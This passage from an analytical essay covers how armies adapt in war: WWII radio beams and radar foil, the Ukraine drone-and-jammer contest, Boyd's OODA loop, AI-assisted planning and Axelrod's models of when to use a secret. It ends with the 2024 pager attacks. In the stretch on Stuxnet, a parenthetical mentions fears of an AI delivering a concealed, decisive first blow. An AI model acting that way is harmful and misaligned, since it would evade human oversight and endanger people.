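The race between Russia's jet drones and Ukraine's interceptors is partly between organisations, and much of it takes place in workshops, headquarters and ministries. Murray, in *Military Adaptation in War*, distinguishes wartime adaptation from peacetime innovation. An army at peace has time to think but no enemy to test its ideas on. In war it learns something from every battle, but it has little time, and the enemy is changing too.

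To counter a new weapon, an army has to notice what is going wrong, find a countermeasure, produce it in quantity and distribute it to the units that need it. Suppose noticing takes 2 weeks, finding a countermeasure 1, production 20 and distribution 7, for a total of 30 weeks. Engineers who worked twice as fast would cut the total only to 29.5 weeks, while a second production line that halved manufacturing time would cut it to 20. In practice the steps overlap, but a side with better engineers can still adapt more slowly.

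### Where the time goes

Murray thinks armies are often bad at noticing that they need to adapt. Most try to impose their prewar ideas on the war they are fighting, and change only after heavy losses. He attributes this partly to discipline. Soldiers need it to hold together under fire, but to adapt, an army also needs subordinates who will tell their superiors they are wrong. One of his examples is the Royal Air Force, which entered the Second World War without having faced the question of whether its crews could find their targets. In August 1941, almost two years into the war, an official study of photographs found that only one in three crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

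A disaster can shorten this step. On the night of 8 August 1942, a Japanese squadron surprised the Allied ships guarding the Guadalcanal landings, and the Allies lost four heavy cruisers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Adapt, Innovate, and Adapt Some More* describes how Rear Admiral Norman Scott then drilled American crews in night fighting, and how they fought two much more even battles about 90 days later. The Americans already had the ships and the radar, so they didn't have to wait for new equipment to be built.

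American submarine crews waited much longer for torpedoes that worked. They reported failures from the start of the war, but the navy's ordnance experts at first tended to blame the crews. The navy had fixed the problem only by 1944. Submarines sank 134 Japanese ships in 1942, 284 in 1943 and 492 in 1944. More submarines and better tactics also contributed to that rise.

Meir Finkel, an Israeli colonel who studied how armies recover from surprise, thinks armies should focus less on predicting the next war and more on recovering quickly when their predictions fail. The U.S. Naval Institute summarises his four conditions for this: a doctrine that people may question, a variety of units and weapons, commanders who let juniors improvise, and a fast way to pass on lessons. Variety helps because the army may already have a unit or weapon that can counter a surprise. The four conditions leave out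 factories, which matter more in a long war than in a short one.

Frank Hoffman's *Mars Adapting*, quoted in SCSP's *Adaptation War*, describes a tension between exploiting the skills an organisation already has and exploring new ones. An army that only exploits its existing skills gets very good at outdated methods, while one that is always exploring picks up many skills but doesn't learn any of them well enough.

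Lessons can also fail to spread between allies. Britain had been fighting German submarines for more than two years when the United States entered the war in December 1941, but the US Navy did not set up a single command for the anti-submarine campaign until May 1943.

### The battle of the beams

The contest over German navigation beams in 1940 and 1941 is unusually easy to date. German bombers used radio beams to find British cities at night. In the first system, Knickebein, a pilot flew along a narrow beam from a transmitter on the Continent. He heard a steady note while he was on course and dots or dashes if he drifted to one side, and he bombed where a second beam crossed the first. X-Gerät was similar but used more beams and higher frequencies, and it was more precise. Only a specialist unit carried it, and its crews dropped fire bombs to mark the target for others. Y-Gerät used a single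 beam. The aircraft sent a signal back to a ground station, which measured the aircraft's distance and told the crew when to bomb.

| System | German use over Britain | British answer | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knickebein | Trials by June 1940, heavy raids from September | Improvised jammers in the summer, purpose-built ones by September | None for the heavy raids |
| X-Gerät | From 13 August 1940 | First jammers in November, with a fault corrected late that month | Over three months |
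| Y-Gerät | On a small scale from late 1940 | False distance signals from February 1941 | A few months |

Britain countered Knickebein so early because it noticed the beams before they had done much harm. R. V. Jones, a young physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, pieced the system together from prisoners' remarks, papers found in crashed bombers and a decoded message. On 21 June 1940 he explained it to Churchill, and that night a British aircraft found the beam. Britain adapted hospital equipment to make the first jammers.

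X-Gerät took longer to counter. A few jammers were working when bombers killed more than 500 people in Coventry on 14 November, but by Jones's later account their signal had the wrong tone and the German receivers filtered it out. Engineers learned the right tone from a set in a bomber that had come down on the Dorset coast eight days before the raid. Even correct jamming might not have saved Coventry, because the night was clear and moonlit. From early December the British also lit decoy fires in open country, because the crews who followed the specialist unit tended to bomb whatever was already burning.

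The British were better prepared for Y-Gerät, which happened to use a frequency that the BBC's idle television transmitter in London could broadcast on. The transmitter sent the distance signal back to the Germans and spoiled their measurements.

German commanders were slow to notice that the British were interfering with their beams. Churchill later wrote that for two months nobody dared to tell Göring, the head of the air force. If that is true, it is a clear case of the problem Murray describes, in which a strict hierarchy stops bad news from reaching the top.

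Germany lost the use of all three systems, but the bombing went on. London was too big to miss and lay on a river that crews could follow by moonlight. Air raids had killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain by mid-May 1941, when Germany was moving most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union. Murray, in *German and British Adaptations and the Context of German Strategic Decision Making*, treats June 1940 to the end of May 1941 as the proper period for studying how the two sides adapted, since the daylight Battle of Britain was only the first part of it. Neither side had run out of ideas by the end of that period, so nobody knows who would have gained the advantage if the contest had continued.

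### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

The contest between drones and jammers in Ukraine has lasted more than four times as long. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) divides its first four years into eight phases. In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian soldiers used small commercial drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away. Russia brought up truck-mounted jammers, and by the autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries. First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target through a camera, arrived in early 2023. Jammers then shrank during the year from trucks weighing several tons to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms that soldiers could carry.

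Pilots escaped many of these jammers by changing frequency. In 2023 most FPV drones used two bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, for which Molloy interviewed 38 soldiers, manufacturers and other specialists. Neither army has nearly enough jammers to cover the wider range.

The largest single step was to stop using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies and receives the pilot's commands through it, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, documented the first Russian fibre-optic drone on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainians had copied it a week later.

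The copying was quick because the solution was already known. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000. At that price, cable for a 15-kilometre flight would have cost $30,000, many times the price of an ordinary FPV drone. Both countries bought cable from China, but Russia scaled up first, starting in November 2024 according to Kostiuk and colleagues. It used the drones in its Kursk region to attack Ukrainian supply routes that jammers had protected. In January 2026 both sides' fibre-optic drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres, and Molloy reports later flights of 40 to 50 kilometres.

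No jammer can stop these drones, so soldiers shoot at them with shotguns. The cables also snag on trees, so pilots have to fly slowly in woodland. Interceptor drones were another answer, but Russia soon found ways round them. In a March 2025 article for the Lowy Institute, the retired general Mick Ryan describes Russian crews flying higher, repainting their drones and dodging when an interceptor approached. They had learned partly from videos of interceptions that people posted on social media. Such publicity helps an enemy notice a new tactic sooner, without any effort of its own.

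The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes how Russia used fog against Ukrainian drones in late 2025 and how Ukraine responded. Most Ukrainian drones had daylight cameras, so from October Russian armoured vehicles advanced under thick fog, and in early November they broke into the defences around the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine began fitting thermal cameras to a significant share of its small drones. Russia's average gains peaked at around 27 square miles a day on 1 and 2 December and fell to 4 by the end of the year. The timing is consistent with the cameras ending Russia's advantage, though tired troops and changes in the weather could have caused some of the decline.

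In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink, an American satellite internet service, on long-range drones. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, points out that Russian pilots had been steering these drones by live video at distances once reserved for strategic weapons. Unlike earlier countermeasures, this one restricted a service that belonged to neither army, so it could take effect without a new device for every unit. Later in the year the contest shifted to Russia's jet-powered drones.

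Estimates of how long one round of adaptation takes vary from weeks to months. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at CNA, concluded in the summer of 2025 that the two sides were developing drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. Molloy says a major change to a long-range drone takes four to six weeks. Ryan reports in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that Ukrainians who plan strikes deep inside Russia told him a method that works one week can be out of date a week or two later.

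These figures mostly describe modifications, such as a new frequency or flight path. Small advantages like these last a few weeks in Ukraine, but larger ones can last longer. Jammers still had no effect on the cable of fibre-optic drones more than two years after the first one appeared.

### Workshops against a state programme

Ukraine and Russia organise adaptation in opposite ways. Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes Ukraine's system as distributed. Hundreds of firms and volunteer groups work directly with front-line units, many of which keep their own repair shops and stocks of parts. A drone operator with a problem in the morning may be talking to an engineer by the afternoon, and successful fixes spread through friends and messaging groups. In Russia, the state leads in choosing and mass-producing weapons.

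One would expect the Ukrainian system to be quicker at noticing problems and finding answers, and the Russian one to be quicker at production. The fibre-optic drone fits that expectation well. Either system could be quicker at spreading the answer, because a messaging group is fast but reaches only its members, while an order reaches everyone but depends on someone senior issuing it.

When Ryan visited Ukraine in October 2025, Ukrainian front-line commanders told him that Russia had moved slightly ahead in tactical adaptation. A year earlier, he would have said that Ukraine led there. He judged that Russia still led in strategic adaptation. Russia makes a limited number of standard drone models, while Ukraine uses dozens and perhaps hundreds, each needing its own parts and training. Russia has also formed elite drone units called Rubicon, which change their tactics quickly and share what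 they learn. They mainly target the control centres of Ukrainian drone operators, on whom Ukraine's own learning depends.

The evidence for the tactical lead is the impressions of commanders under severe pressure, and Ryan calls the lead marginal. Six months later Zagorodnyuk judged that each side was ahead in some areas. The two systems have also grown more alike. Molloy finds that Ukrainian industry is moving towards fewer, standard designs, and Rubicon gives Russia some of the freedom to experiment that Ukrainian brigades have had for years.

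Money limits Ukraine as much as organisation does. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, the Ukrainian government can afford to buy only about a third of what the country's arms factories could produce.

### Battlefield, strategic and international learning

In SCSP's report, Ryan distinguishes three levels of adaptation. Battlefield adaptation covers weapons, tactics and how units are organised. Strategic adaptation involves the whole country, as when Russia put part of its economy on a war footing in 2022 or Ukraine built a long-range strike force from almost nothing. International adaptation happens when countries learn from one another's wars.

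A side can adapt well at one level of war and badly at another. Murray's example is the German army of the two world wars, which adapted superbly in battle but was so incompetent at strategy that it twice helped bring on national catastrophe.

North Korea is an example at the international level. Its soldiers arrived in Russia in October 2024 and soon fought in the Kursk region, attacking in large groups with little artillery or drone support. The Ukrainians killed many of them. By February 2025 the survivors had changed their formations, learned to avoid and shoot down drones, and begun to coordinate with Russian units. Estimates put their dead and wounded at about 4,000. If the lessons reach the rest of the North Korean army, it will have learned in a few months what took Russia nearly three years.

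Iran supplied Russia with the Shahed drone and seems to have learned from how Russia used it. In April 2024 Iran launched 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, in the sort of mixed attack Russia had been making on Ukraine. It launched the drones first to draw the defenders' fire. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of the drones and missiles. Iran had copied the method accurately enough, but it faced a much stronger defence, and Israel and its allies could also study the war in Ukraine.

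Ryan calls China, Russia, Iran and North Korea a learning and adaptation bloc, and says that when one of them learns, all of them can. He acknowledges that their cooperation has limits, and that Russia stood aside when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Ukraine passes its lessons to NATO countries, which he thinks are applying them too slowly. A country choosing a new weapon risks finding that its next opponent has already seen it in another war and is partway through the response lag.

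### A curve for the pace of attacks

Estimates of how fast armies learn usually come from people who talk to soldiers. Neil Johnson, a physicist then at the University of Miami, and seven co-authors tried to get at the pace of a conflict from casualty records. In *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*, published in *Science* in 2011, they looked at the intervals between fatal attacks on foreign troops in the provinces of Iraq and Afghanistan, and fitted them to the equation

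T(n) = T(1) × n^(−b)

Here T(1) is the first interval, T(n) is the nth, and b measures how quickly the intervals shrink as attacks accumulate. If b is zero, attacks keep coming at the same rate. If it is negative, they slow down. With T(1) = 100 days and b = 0.5, the intervals are:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| 1st | 100 days |
| 4th | 50 days |
| 25th | 20 days |
| 100th | 10 days |

Each doubling of the number of attacks cuts the interval by about 29 per cent. The first 100 intervals would take about five years, compared with 27 if the interval had stayed the same. Manufacturers have long used the same kind of curve to describe how the time to build an aircraft falls as a factory builds more.

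Johnson and his co-authors found that, across provinces, the first interval and b were related closely enough to suggest a forecast from the first few attacks. They explained the curve as a race in which insurgents and soldiers both keep adapting, and the attack rate depends on how far ahead the insurgents are. In this model, b should be about 0.5 if the insurgents' lead changes by independent random steps, and 1 if every step increases their lead.

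The fit is interesting, but the explanation is much less secure. If one insurgent cell carries out a fatal attack every 100 days, ten such cells would together average one every 10 days, even if none of them had learned anything. In 2012, Aaron Clauset and Kristian Gleditsch found a similar acceleration among terrorist organisations worldwide and attributed it to the organisations' growth. The organisations attacked more often as they gained experience, but their attacks did not become deadlier. More foreign troops on patrol would also shorten the intervals between attacks by giving insurgents more targets.

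The curve also has limits as a forecast. The intervals it predicts keep shrinking as long as b is positive, but real campaigns end or change character, and the equation cannot predict when. With only a handful of early attacks, one unlucky patrol could change the estimate of b considerably. And b measures only how often attacks kill someone. In Afghanistan, the number of bombs of the kind Trebbi and colleagues studied rose sharply for several years, while the chance that any one of them would cause a casualty hardly changed.

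### Has fast learning moved the war?

On land, fast learning by both sides has shifted very little territory in Ukraine for the effort involved. Russia held about 7 per cent of the country before February 2022 and had taken another 12 per cent by mid-2025, much of it in the first weeks. By the autumn of 2026 the front was hardly moving in either direction. Ryan concluded from the evidence up to mid-2025 that adaptation had helped Ukraine more than Russia. After the October visit he thought Ukraine was preventing a Russian victory but probably could not win with the resources it had.

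A stalemate could arise because both sides adapt equally fast, or because each has learned to stop the other from moving. Zagorodnyuk argues for something close to the second explanation. Drones now detect almost any group of vehicles or soldiers near the front and strike it before it can reach the enemy, so Russian infantry advance a few men at a time. If drones favour the defender this strongly, a side could adapt much faster than its enemy and still capture very little territory.

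A stalemate can also be a considerable achievement. Russia has nearly four times Ukraine's population and a larger arms industry. If Ukraine had still been using its 2022 drones and tactics in 2025, it would probably have lost far more ground, and Russia would have been in similar trouble if its army had stopped learning. In that sense, each side's adaptation has cancelled out most of the other's.

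At sea the result was different. Ukraine had almost no navy, but its missiles and explosive drone boats sank or damaged enough Russian warships to drive the Black Sea Fleet out of the western part of the sea and reopen the route for Ukrainian exports. In *The Quick and the Dead*, Clark, Patt and Crone credit this to a force that kept changing its equipment and methods between engagements faster than the Russians could respond. Russia was also handicapped because Turkey had closed the straits to warships from outside. Ukraine kept its lead at sea because Russia would have needed years to build replacements for its large ships.

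Ukraine's long-range drones may be having a slower effect. Ukraine launched 110 of them in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026. Molloy reports estimates that they had disabled at least a third of Russia's oil-refining capacity by June 2026. Russia has moved some factories out of range and surrounded Moscow with more than 100 air defence systems, but a strike hit the city's main refinery on 18 June. The strikes had not persuaded Russia to stop fighting by the end of the year.

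Even on land, a short-lived advantage sometimes had lasting results. Russia's armoured advance under the fog worked for only a few weeks, but it hastened the fall of Pokrovsk, and Ukraine did not retake the city after thermal cameras ended the advantage.

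## Does deciding faster than the opponent prevent adaptation?

When Russia attacked under cover of fog in late 2025, Ukraine had several weeks to fit thermal cameras to its drones. A faster attacker might have finished before any countermeasure was ready. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who turned to military theory after leaving the Air Force in 1975, built his work around this possibility. He wrote little, but gave long briefings that he revised until the 1990s.

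### Boyd's loop

Boyd described people in a conflict as repeating four steps: they observe, orient, decide and act. The theory is usually called the OODA loop, after the steps' initials. A pilot sees an aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a turn, makes it, and looks again. Orienting means making sense of what one sees, and Boyd thought it depended on a person's inheritance, culture and experience as well as on events.

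In slides published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd advised a pilot or general to keep a faster tempo than the enemy "or, better yet," to get inside the enemy's decision loop. The enemy's picture of the situation would then never match the situation he faced.

Suppose one side changes the situation every T hours and the other takes L hours to respond. If T is shorter than L, each response takes effect after the situation it was meant for has changed. With T at 4 hours and L at 9, an army's response to what it saw at noon takes effect at 9 pm, after the situation has changed at 4 pm and again at 8 pm. If the army could respond in 3 hours, its response would take effect at 3 pm, before the first change.

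The faster side's changes also have to make the enemy's earlier response useless. A minefield laid against one attack may stop the next one too. The faster side must also be unpredictable, because an enemy who guesses its next move can start responding before it comes. Boyd therefore wanted variety as well as rapidity, but he warned in *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing from the 1980s, that without harmony and initiative the two would throw one's own side into chaos.

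In the same briefing, Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the point of main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Someone who misunderstands the situation therefore gains nothing by going through the loop faster. Boyd's only sketch of the loop, in *The Essence of Winning and Losing*, includes a path straight from orientation to action, which represents how a well-trained pilot can act without stopping to decide.

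### The Sabres in Korea

Many writers trace the loop to the Korean War, in which American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. In the late 1970s Boyd told audiences that the Sabres had shot down at least ten MiGs for every Sabre lost, although the MiG could climb and accelerate better. He credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave its pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch manoeuvres quickly. American pilots therefore completed their loops faster, and their opponents could not keep up.

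The US Air Force had credited Sabre pilots with 792 MiGs for 78 losses. According to *Lessons from the Korean War* (2025), later studies cut the ratio to about 5 to 1. Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, collects the estimates of several historians. (He had once accepted the 10 to 1 figure himself.)

| Estimate | MiGs lost per Sabre |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, end of the war | About 10 |
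| Werrell | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson | 5.8 |
| Cleaver | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Much of the disagreement is about how many Sabres to count. The history site Weapons and Warfare reports that Soviet sources admit the loss of 309 MiGs to Sabres and Chinese archives 224, while a defector guessed that North Korea lost at least 100, for a total of 633. Dividing that total by the official count of 78 Sabres lost to MiGs gives a ratio of 8.1. Dividing it by the 110 Sabre losses that the Air Force attributed to enemy action of all kinds gives 5.8. Even if MiGs had caused all 224 Sabre losses, including the accidents, the ratio would be 2.8. Cleaver's estimate therefore looks too low, unless the other side's admitted losses are badly wrong.

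The Sabres' average kill ratio combines very different results against different opponents. Dildy and Thompson put the ratio at only 1.4 to 1 against two elite Soviet divisions, and at about 9 to 1 against everyone else. The Sabres had much the same canopies and controls in both cases, so the pilots' training and experience probably explain most of the difference. Boyd's defenders could fairly reply that training is part of orientation, but they would then be giving up the claim that the quicker aircraft explains the result.

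Some MiGs were also lost for reasons that had little to do with dogfighting. At very high speeds they could flip into a spin. One Russian historian found that almost half of two Soviet divisions' losses in the first eight months of 1952 happened during take-off or landing, when Sabres ambushed the MiGs over their own airfields. The Soviets responded by moving two regiments to airfields further back, from which they could patrol over the forward ones.

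Boyd said the loop came from flight tests in the 1970s, not from Korea. In those tests, the prototype of the F-16 beat a rival by far more than his calculations had predicted. He attributed this to its ability to change manoeuvres faster. Still, Korea is one of three examples near the start of his main briefing, along with the 1976 Israeli raid that rescued hostages at Entebbe in Uganda and Germany's defeat of France in 1940.

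### France in 1940

France is the strongest case for Boyd's theory. The German offensive began on 10 May, and on 13 May armoured divisions that had come through the Ardennes forest attacked across the River Meuse at Sedan. Weapons and Warfare gives German timings for that evening, and another article on the site gives French ones:

| Time | Germans | French |
|---|---|---|
| 5.30 pm | Engineers start a bridge | – |
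| 7 pm | Infantry 2.5 km beyond the river | General Lafontaine has two infantry regiments and two light tank battalions for a counter-attack |
| 10 pm | Infantry about 3 km further on | – |
| 11 pm | Bridge ready, first tanks cross | – |
| 4 am, 14 May | – | Lafontaine issues the order |
| Morning, 14 May | Tanks across the river | Counter-attack begins |

At 7 pm, and for another four hours, Lafontaine could have faced German infantry without tanks. He took nine hours just to issue the order, so his troops met tanks as well as the infantry he had been told to attack. An order within an hour or two would have given them a chance, though they would have had to move in the dark alongside units that German bombing had badly shaken.

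The French doctrine of methodical battle had not prepared commanders for this pace, and some of them also misread what was happening. General Huntziger, whose army held Sedan, heard shortly after 6 pm that forty Germans had crossed the river. Weapons and Warfare quotes his reply: "There will be just that number of prisoners." The news had reached him quickly, but he did not think it serious. *The Sedan sector in detail*, on the same site, explains that even after the breakthrough the French expected it to lose momentum, as breakthroughs in the First World War had.

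That expectation was reasonable. German tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium, but most of the German infantry was days behind, and the corridor between them had long, thinly held sides. German commanders ordered a halt on 17 May because they feared an attack from the south, and a small British tank attack at Arras on 21 May alarmed them badly. But France had sent much of its reserve towards the Netherlands and had little left to strike with. Against an opponent that had a strong reserve and responded faster, the same advance might now be a standard example of overreach.

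The French did adapt. By early June General Weygand, the new commander-in-chief, had arranged a deeper defence along the rivers Somme and Aisne, in which troops held villages and woods as strongpoints and kept fighting after tanks had passed them. When the Germans attacked on 5 June, they met much stiffer resistance than in May. But France had already lost many of its best divisions, and the new line broke within days. France signed an armistice on 22 June. The response lag, from Sedan to the new defence, was about three weeks, which is quick for an army changing how it fights but was too slow to save France.

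In 1941 Germany used similar methods against the Soviet Union and took more than three million prisoners by the end of the year. The Soviets reacted slowly at first, as the French had, but they survived long enough to adapt. Moscow is about 1,000 kilometres from the 1941 frontier, whereas the Channel is about 250 from Sedan, and the Soviet Union kept raising new armies as it lost old ones. In December it counter-attacked outside Moscow. Deciding faster therefore wins a war outright only if it does enough damage to defeat the opponent before he adapts.

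### Boyd's critics and his defenders

In *The Weakness of OODA*, Cavanaugh (2021) calls the loop a good idea that people apply too liberally. He thinks it belongs to tactics, and that strategists who rely on it think only about speed. A Soviet general in 1941 had good reason to consider delay, because it was helping his side.

Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air commodore, argues in his introduction to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a collection of Boyd's lectures, that such critics have mostly attacked a simplified version of Boyd's ideas. Boyd cared about tempo relative to the enemy and wanted it to vary, because the enemy can learn to expect an army that always moves fast. Osinga agrees that going round the loop quickly is not enough at the strategic level. The British officer J. P. Storr had objected that a real headquarters makes many decisions at once rather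 than following a single loop. Osinga replies that Boyd knew this and wanted small units to work at a fast rhythm within the slower rhythm of the commands above them.

Osinga reads Boyd's real aim as reducing the enemy's ability to adapt. An army can do this by cutting the links between enemy units, giving enemy commanders more threats than they can handle, or isolating the enemy from allies. Osinga notes that Boyd, like Luttwak, believed successful methods provoke counters. If so, attacking the enemy's means of responding is a sensible way to delay those counters. American raids on bomb-makers in Iraq worked in much the same way, and didn't depend on deciding faster than each bomb-maker.

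This is a better theory than the slogan about speed, but it is harder to test. *Speed versus Quickness*, a post on the blog Slightly East of New, describes a hypothetical side with slower loops that wins because it understands its opponent better. According to the post, Boyd would say this side had the quicker loop because it controlled the pace. But if the winner counts as quicker because it is winning, the claim that the quicker side wins is true by definition. Osinga also concedes that Boyd never tested the loop as a hypothesis and chose his historical examples selectively. France is good evidence that a slow response can be fatal, but Boyd did not count how often the faster side lost.

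Speed can also multiply mistakes. Suppose a headquarters receives a false report and needs six hours to discover the error. It will make two decisions based on the report if it decides every three hours, but 36 if it decides every ten minutes. To benefit from the faster pace, it also has to check its information faster.

### When computers help to decide

Artificial intelligence can greatly shorten the deciding step. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described an experiment in which software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the software's plans were workable. In a later experiment in the series, the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best software's plans workable, compared with 48 per cent of the human staff's. Both were exercises with well-defined problems, and nobody was trying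 to feed the software false information.

An enemy would try to distort what its opponent observes, as the British did when they sent false distance signals to German bombers. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, a NATO-accredited institute, warns that an emphasis on rapid action could worsen the effects of compromised observation and orientation. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, went further, arguing that AI could not reliably support human judgement about strategy at all. AI has improved so much since 2022 that this may no longer hold. But even a very good planner can be wrong about an enemy who controls some of the planner's information.

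Faster planning also does little to speed up production and distribution, and even with computer-aided planning, governments may take months to agree on a new alliance or a larger budget. Deciding faster helps most when the decision accounts for most of the delay and the countermeasure needs no new equipment, as when a drone unit changes frequency.

Giving both sides the same software can still help one more than the other, as the timings at Sedan illustrate. Suppose both armies could have made decisions instantly, and the French still needed three hours to move and attack. Their troops, available at 7 pm, would have struck at 10 pm. The Germans would still have needed five and a half hours to build the bridge, so their tanks could not have crossed before 11 pm. Instant decisions would have favored the French, because their response was delayed mainly by decision-making, while the German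 advance was delayed mainly by construction.

Two fast sides can also react to each other before anyone has checked what is happening. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Armies at war have no exchange to pause them, so each would have to build in its own delays and accept being slower than an enemy without them.

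## How often can the same surprise work?

A side that can't act faster than its enemy can respond may still gain time by keeping a capability secret, because the enemy has little reason to prepare for something it has never seen. Surprise in Luttwak's sense then lasts at least until the first use, which leaves the enemy with evidence such as wreckage, strange radar echoes or a copy of a malicious program. Each use risks exposing the secret, so its owner has to decide when the gain is worth that risk.

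### Saving a secret for later

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) found the same choice behind cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons: whether to use a source of surprise now or save it for later. During the Second World War, for example, British intelligence controlled Germany's spies in Britain and had them send mostly accurate reports for years, so that the Germans would believe the spies in June 1944 when they described the Normandy landings as a diversion.

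Axelrod illustrated the choice with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which each roll costs $3.50, and the player may then either stop and collect $3 per spot or pay to roll again. On average, a player who always accepts the first roll makes $7, one who waits for a three or better makes the maximum of $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3. In his model, the best policy is always to set a minimum stake and save the secret until the stakes reach it.

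The main risk of waiting to use a real secret is that the enemy may discover it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) extended the model to attacks on computers and defined two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that a secret will still work in the next period if its owner does not use it now. Stealth is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner uses it now.

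Suppose a secret works only once, so its stealth is zero, and its persistence is 0.9. In each period the stake is 1 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2. An owner who waits for the large stake has a one-in-five chance of collecting 10 in each period, and otherwise keeps the secret with probability 0.9. The value V of the secret is therefore

V = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × V

which gives V = 2/(1 − 0.72), or about 7.1. When a small stake comes up, the owner can take 1 now or keep a secret worth 0.9 × 7.1, about 6.4, so it should wait. This is a gamble all the same. In two cases out of seven, the enemy finds the secret before a large stake arrives, and the owner gets nothing.

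The best policy changes if the secret is unlikely to last:

| Persistence | Value of waiting for the large stake | Value of using it at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The two policies are equally good when persistence is about 0.36. When persistence is 0.1, the owner should use the secret immediately, even for a stake of 1.

Stealth has the opposite effect from persistence, because an owner who can probably use a secret again loses less by using it today. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, had good stealth. It made some centrifuges speed up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual, and it went undetected for 17 months. But it relied on four separate unknown software flaws, and the repair of any one might have stopped it. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that its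 makers were right to use it as soon as they could. (Stealth has no value if the first use ends the contest, as some writers fear a concealed blow by an AI might.)

Axelrod and Iliev think China made the opposite mistake in 2010. After Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, China, which then supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of rare earths, stopped selling them. Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. In their view, China had wasted this means of coercing others on freeing a fishing captain.

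That judgement was premature. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earths, and within weeks some foreign carmakers had to halt production. Importers had known of the danger for 15 years, but mines and refineries take a long time to build and Chinese supplies were cheaper. Using a weapon starts the response lag, but the lag can be very long if the countermeasure is expensive.

The model also implies that potential victims can misjudge an enemy that seems harmless when little is at stake, because it may be saving its best methods. Axelrod therefore warned that leaders may be most overconfident in their predictions when the stakes are high.

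### Foil over Hamburg

The best-documented test of a single surprise is the metal foil that British bombers dropped to blind German radar. The strips were about 27 centimetres long, half the wavelength of the main German radar for directing guns and fighters, so each strip reflected the radar's signal strongly. A cloud of them filled German screens with false echoes.

Both sides knew about using foil against radar well before either did so in Europe. British tests had shown by the spring of 1942 that it worked, but commanders held it back because the Germans could have copied it at once, and Britain's own radar was just as vulnerable. The Germans had tested foil too, but Göring apparently stopped the work because he feared the British would hear of it. By July 1943 Britain had far more bombers to protect than Germany had to send, and Churchill approved the use of foil.

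| Start of raid, 1943 | Target | Bombers sent | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to July, before foil | Mainly the Ruhr | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| 24 July | Hamburg | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| 27 July | Hamburg | 787 | 17 | 2.2% |
| 29 July | Hamburg | 777 | 28 | 3.6% |
| 2 August | Hamburg | 740 | 30 | 4.1% |
| 17 August | Peenemünde | 596 | 40 | 6.7% |
| 23 August | Berlin | 727 | 56 | 7.7% |

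At the earlier loss rate, Bomber Command would have lost about 145 bombers in the four Hamburg raids instead of 87. Within a month, losses were higher than they had been before Hamburg. The later raids varied in difficulty, with a thunderstorm on 2 August, bright moonlight at Peenemünde and a long flight to Berlin. But over 16 raids on Berlin the following winter, the loss rate was still about 5.4 per cent.

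The Germans recovered mainly by changing how they used their fighters. Until then, a controller on the ground had guided each fighter to a particular bomber, which required a clear radar picture. Now single-seat fighters attacked over the burning city, where their pilots could see the bombers. Controllers also broadcast a running commentary on the bombers' general position so that other crews could find them. The Germans had begun trying single-seat fighters this way before Hamburg, which helps explain why they recovered so quickly. Over the winter they also fitted night fighters with a new radar, SN-2, which the strips did not affect because it used a longer wavelength.

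Even then, the basic idea worked. In July 1944 a German crew landed by mistake at an English airfield in a fighter carrying SN-2, the new radar that had countered the earlier length of foil. That sample was all the British needed to work out the new length, and they began cutting longer strips.

Foil differs from the secret in the worked example because using it gave the enemy the weapon as well as a warning. Germany dropped its own foil over England that autumn. Each side therefore had to weigh its own gain from foil against its enemy's, and for Britain that balance had improved a great deal since 1942. Waiting may have been sensible for that reason, although using foil earlier could have saved some of the crews who died in the meantime.

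### Pagers and lorries

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, exploded almost at once. Israel had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the pagers through front companies. Walkie-talkies blew up the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000.

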